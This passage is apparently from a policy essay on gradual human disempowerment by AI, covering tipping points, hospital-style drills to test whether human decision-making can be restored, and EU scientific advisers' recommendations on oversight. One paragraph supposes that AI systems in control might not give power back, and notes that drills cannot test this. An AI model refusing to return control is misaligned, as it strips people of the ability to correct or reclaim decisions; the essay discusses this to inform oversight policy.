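Nobody knows where the minimum should be. Kulveit and colleagues named the search for tipping points as a research priority, along with ways to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even within military AI, the idea still needs a formal framework and a clear definition. It suggests following the same systems over many years, which might reveal a decline before the worst effects. If policymakers wait until they know the exact threshold, they may already have crossed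 it. It would be safer to set a cautious minimum now and lower it if the evidence allows.

### Keeping a way back

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way to restore their influence. A town that lets AI plan its bus routes has lost little if it could go back to human planners next year. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise, records and procedures.

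A hospital could test whether its staff can still plan beds without AI by turning the AI off for one day every three months, much as it tests its emergency generators. It could record how long the switch took, how many mistakes staff made and whether the results got worse from one test to the next. A description of the AI system could not provide this information. The tests would cost money and might inconvenience patients, and a hospital under pressure would be tempted to skip them.

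Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of agency could be irreversible. People might no longer have the skills to decide for themselves, removing AI from so many institutions might cost too much, and AI systems in control might not give power back. A drill tests the skills well and the cost partially. It provides very little evidence about whether the systems would give up power, because everyone in a drill has agreed in advance to hand control back to people. A government that relied on a foreign company's AI might pass every drill and still have the company refuse to cooperate in a dispute.

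The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, which both advise the European Commission, argue that traditional guard rails for AI are no longer enough. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, they recommend letting lower-risk uses develop faster, but with stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that make it, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents.

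Independent evaluation would address an obvious weakness of OpenAI's September pause, in which the company judged its own repairs. The advisers also recognise that society is becoming dependent on AI as a whole. But their remedy for speed sorts uses of AI by risk, and gradual disempowerment could come from a long series of uses that each look safe. In the company that hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions every year, no single year's transfer would seem alarming. The advisers' call for continuous monitoring could cover this if someone monitors the total as well as the separate systems. Their statement is only advice, so governments would have to turn it into rules.

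The advisers want to protect human agency, and DG Humana asks whose agency that is. In the housing office, more time and better explanations would help the clerk who checks the ranking. They would do less for the applicant, who has no vote in the office and may never learn why she is number 140. Requiring a minimum number of human officials would not give her a vote. She would have some influence over the decision about her home if she had a right to have her case reconsidered by someone with enough time to read it and the power to change the result.
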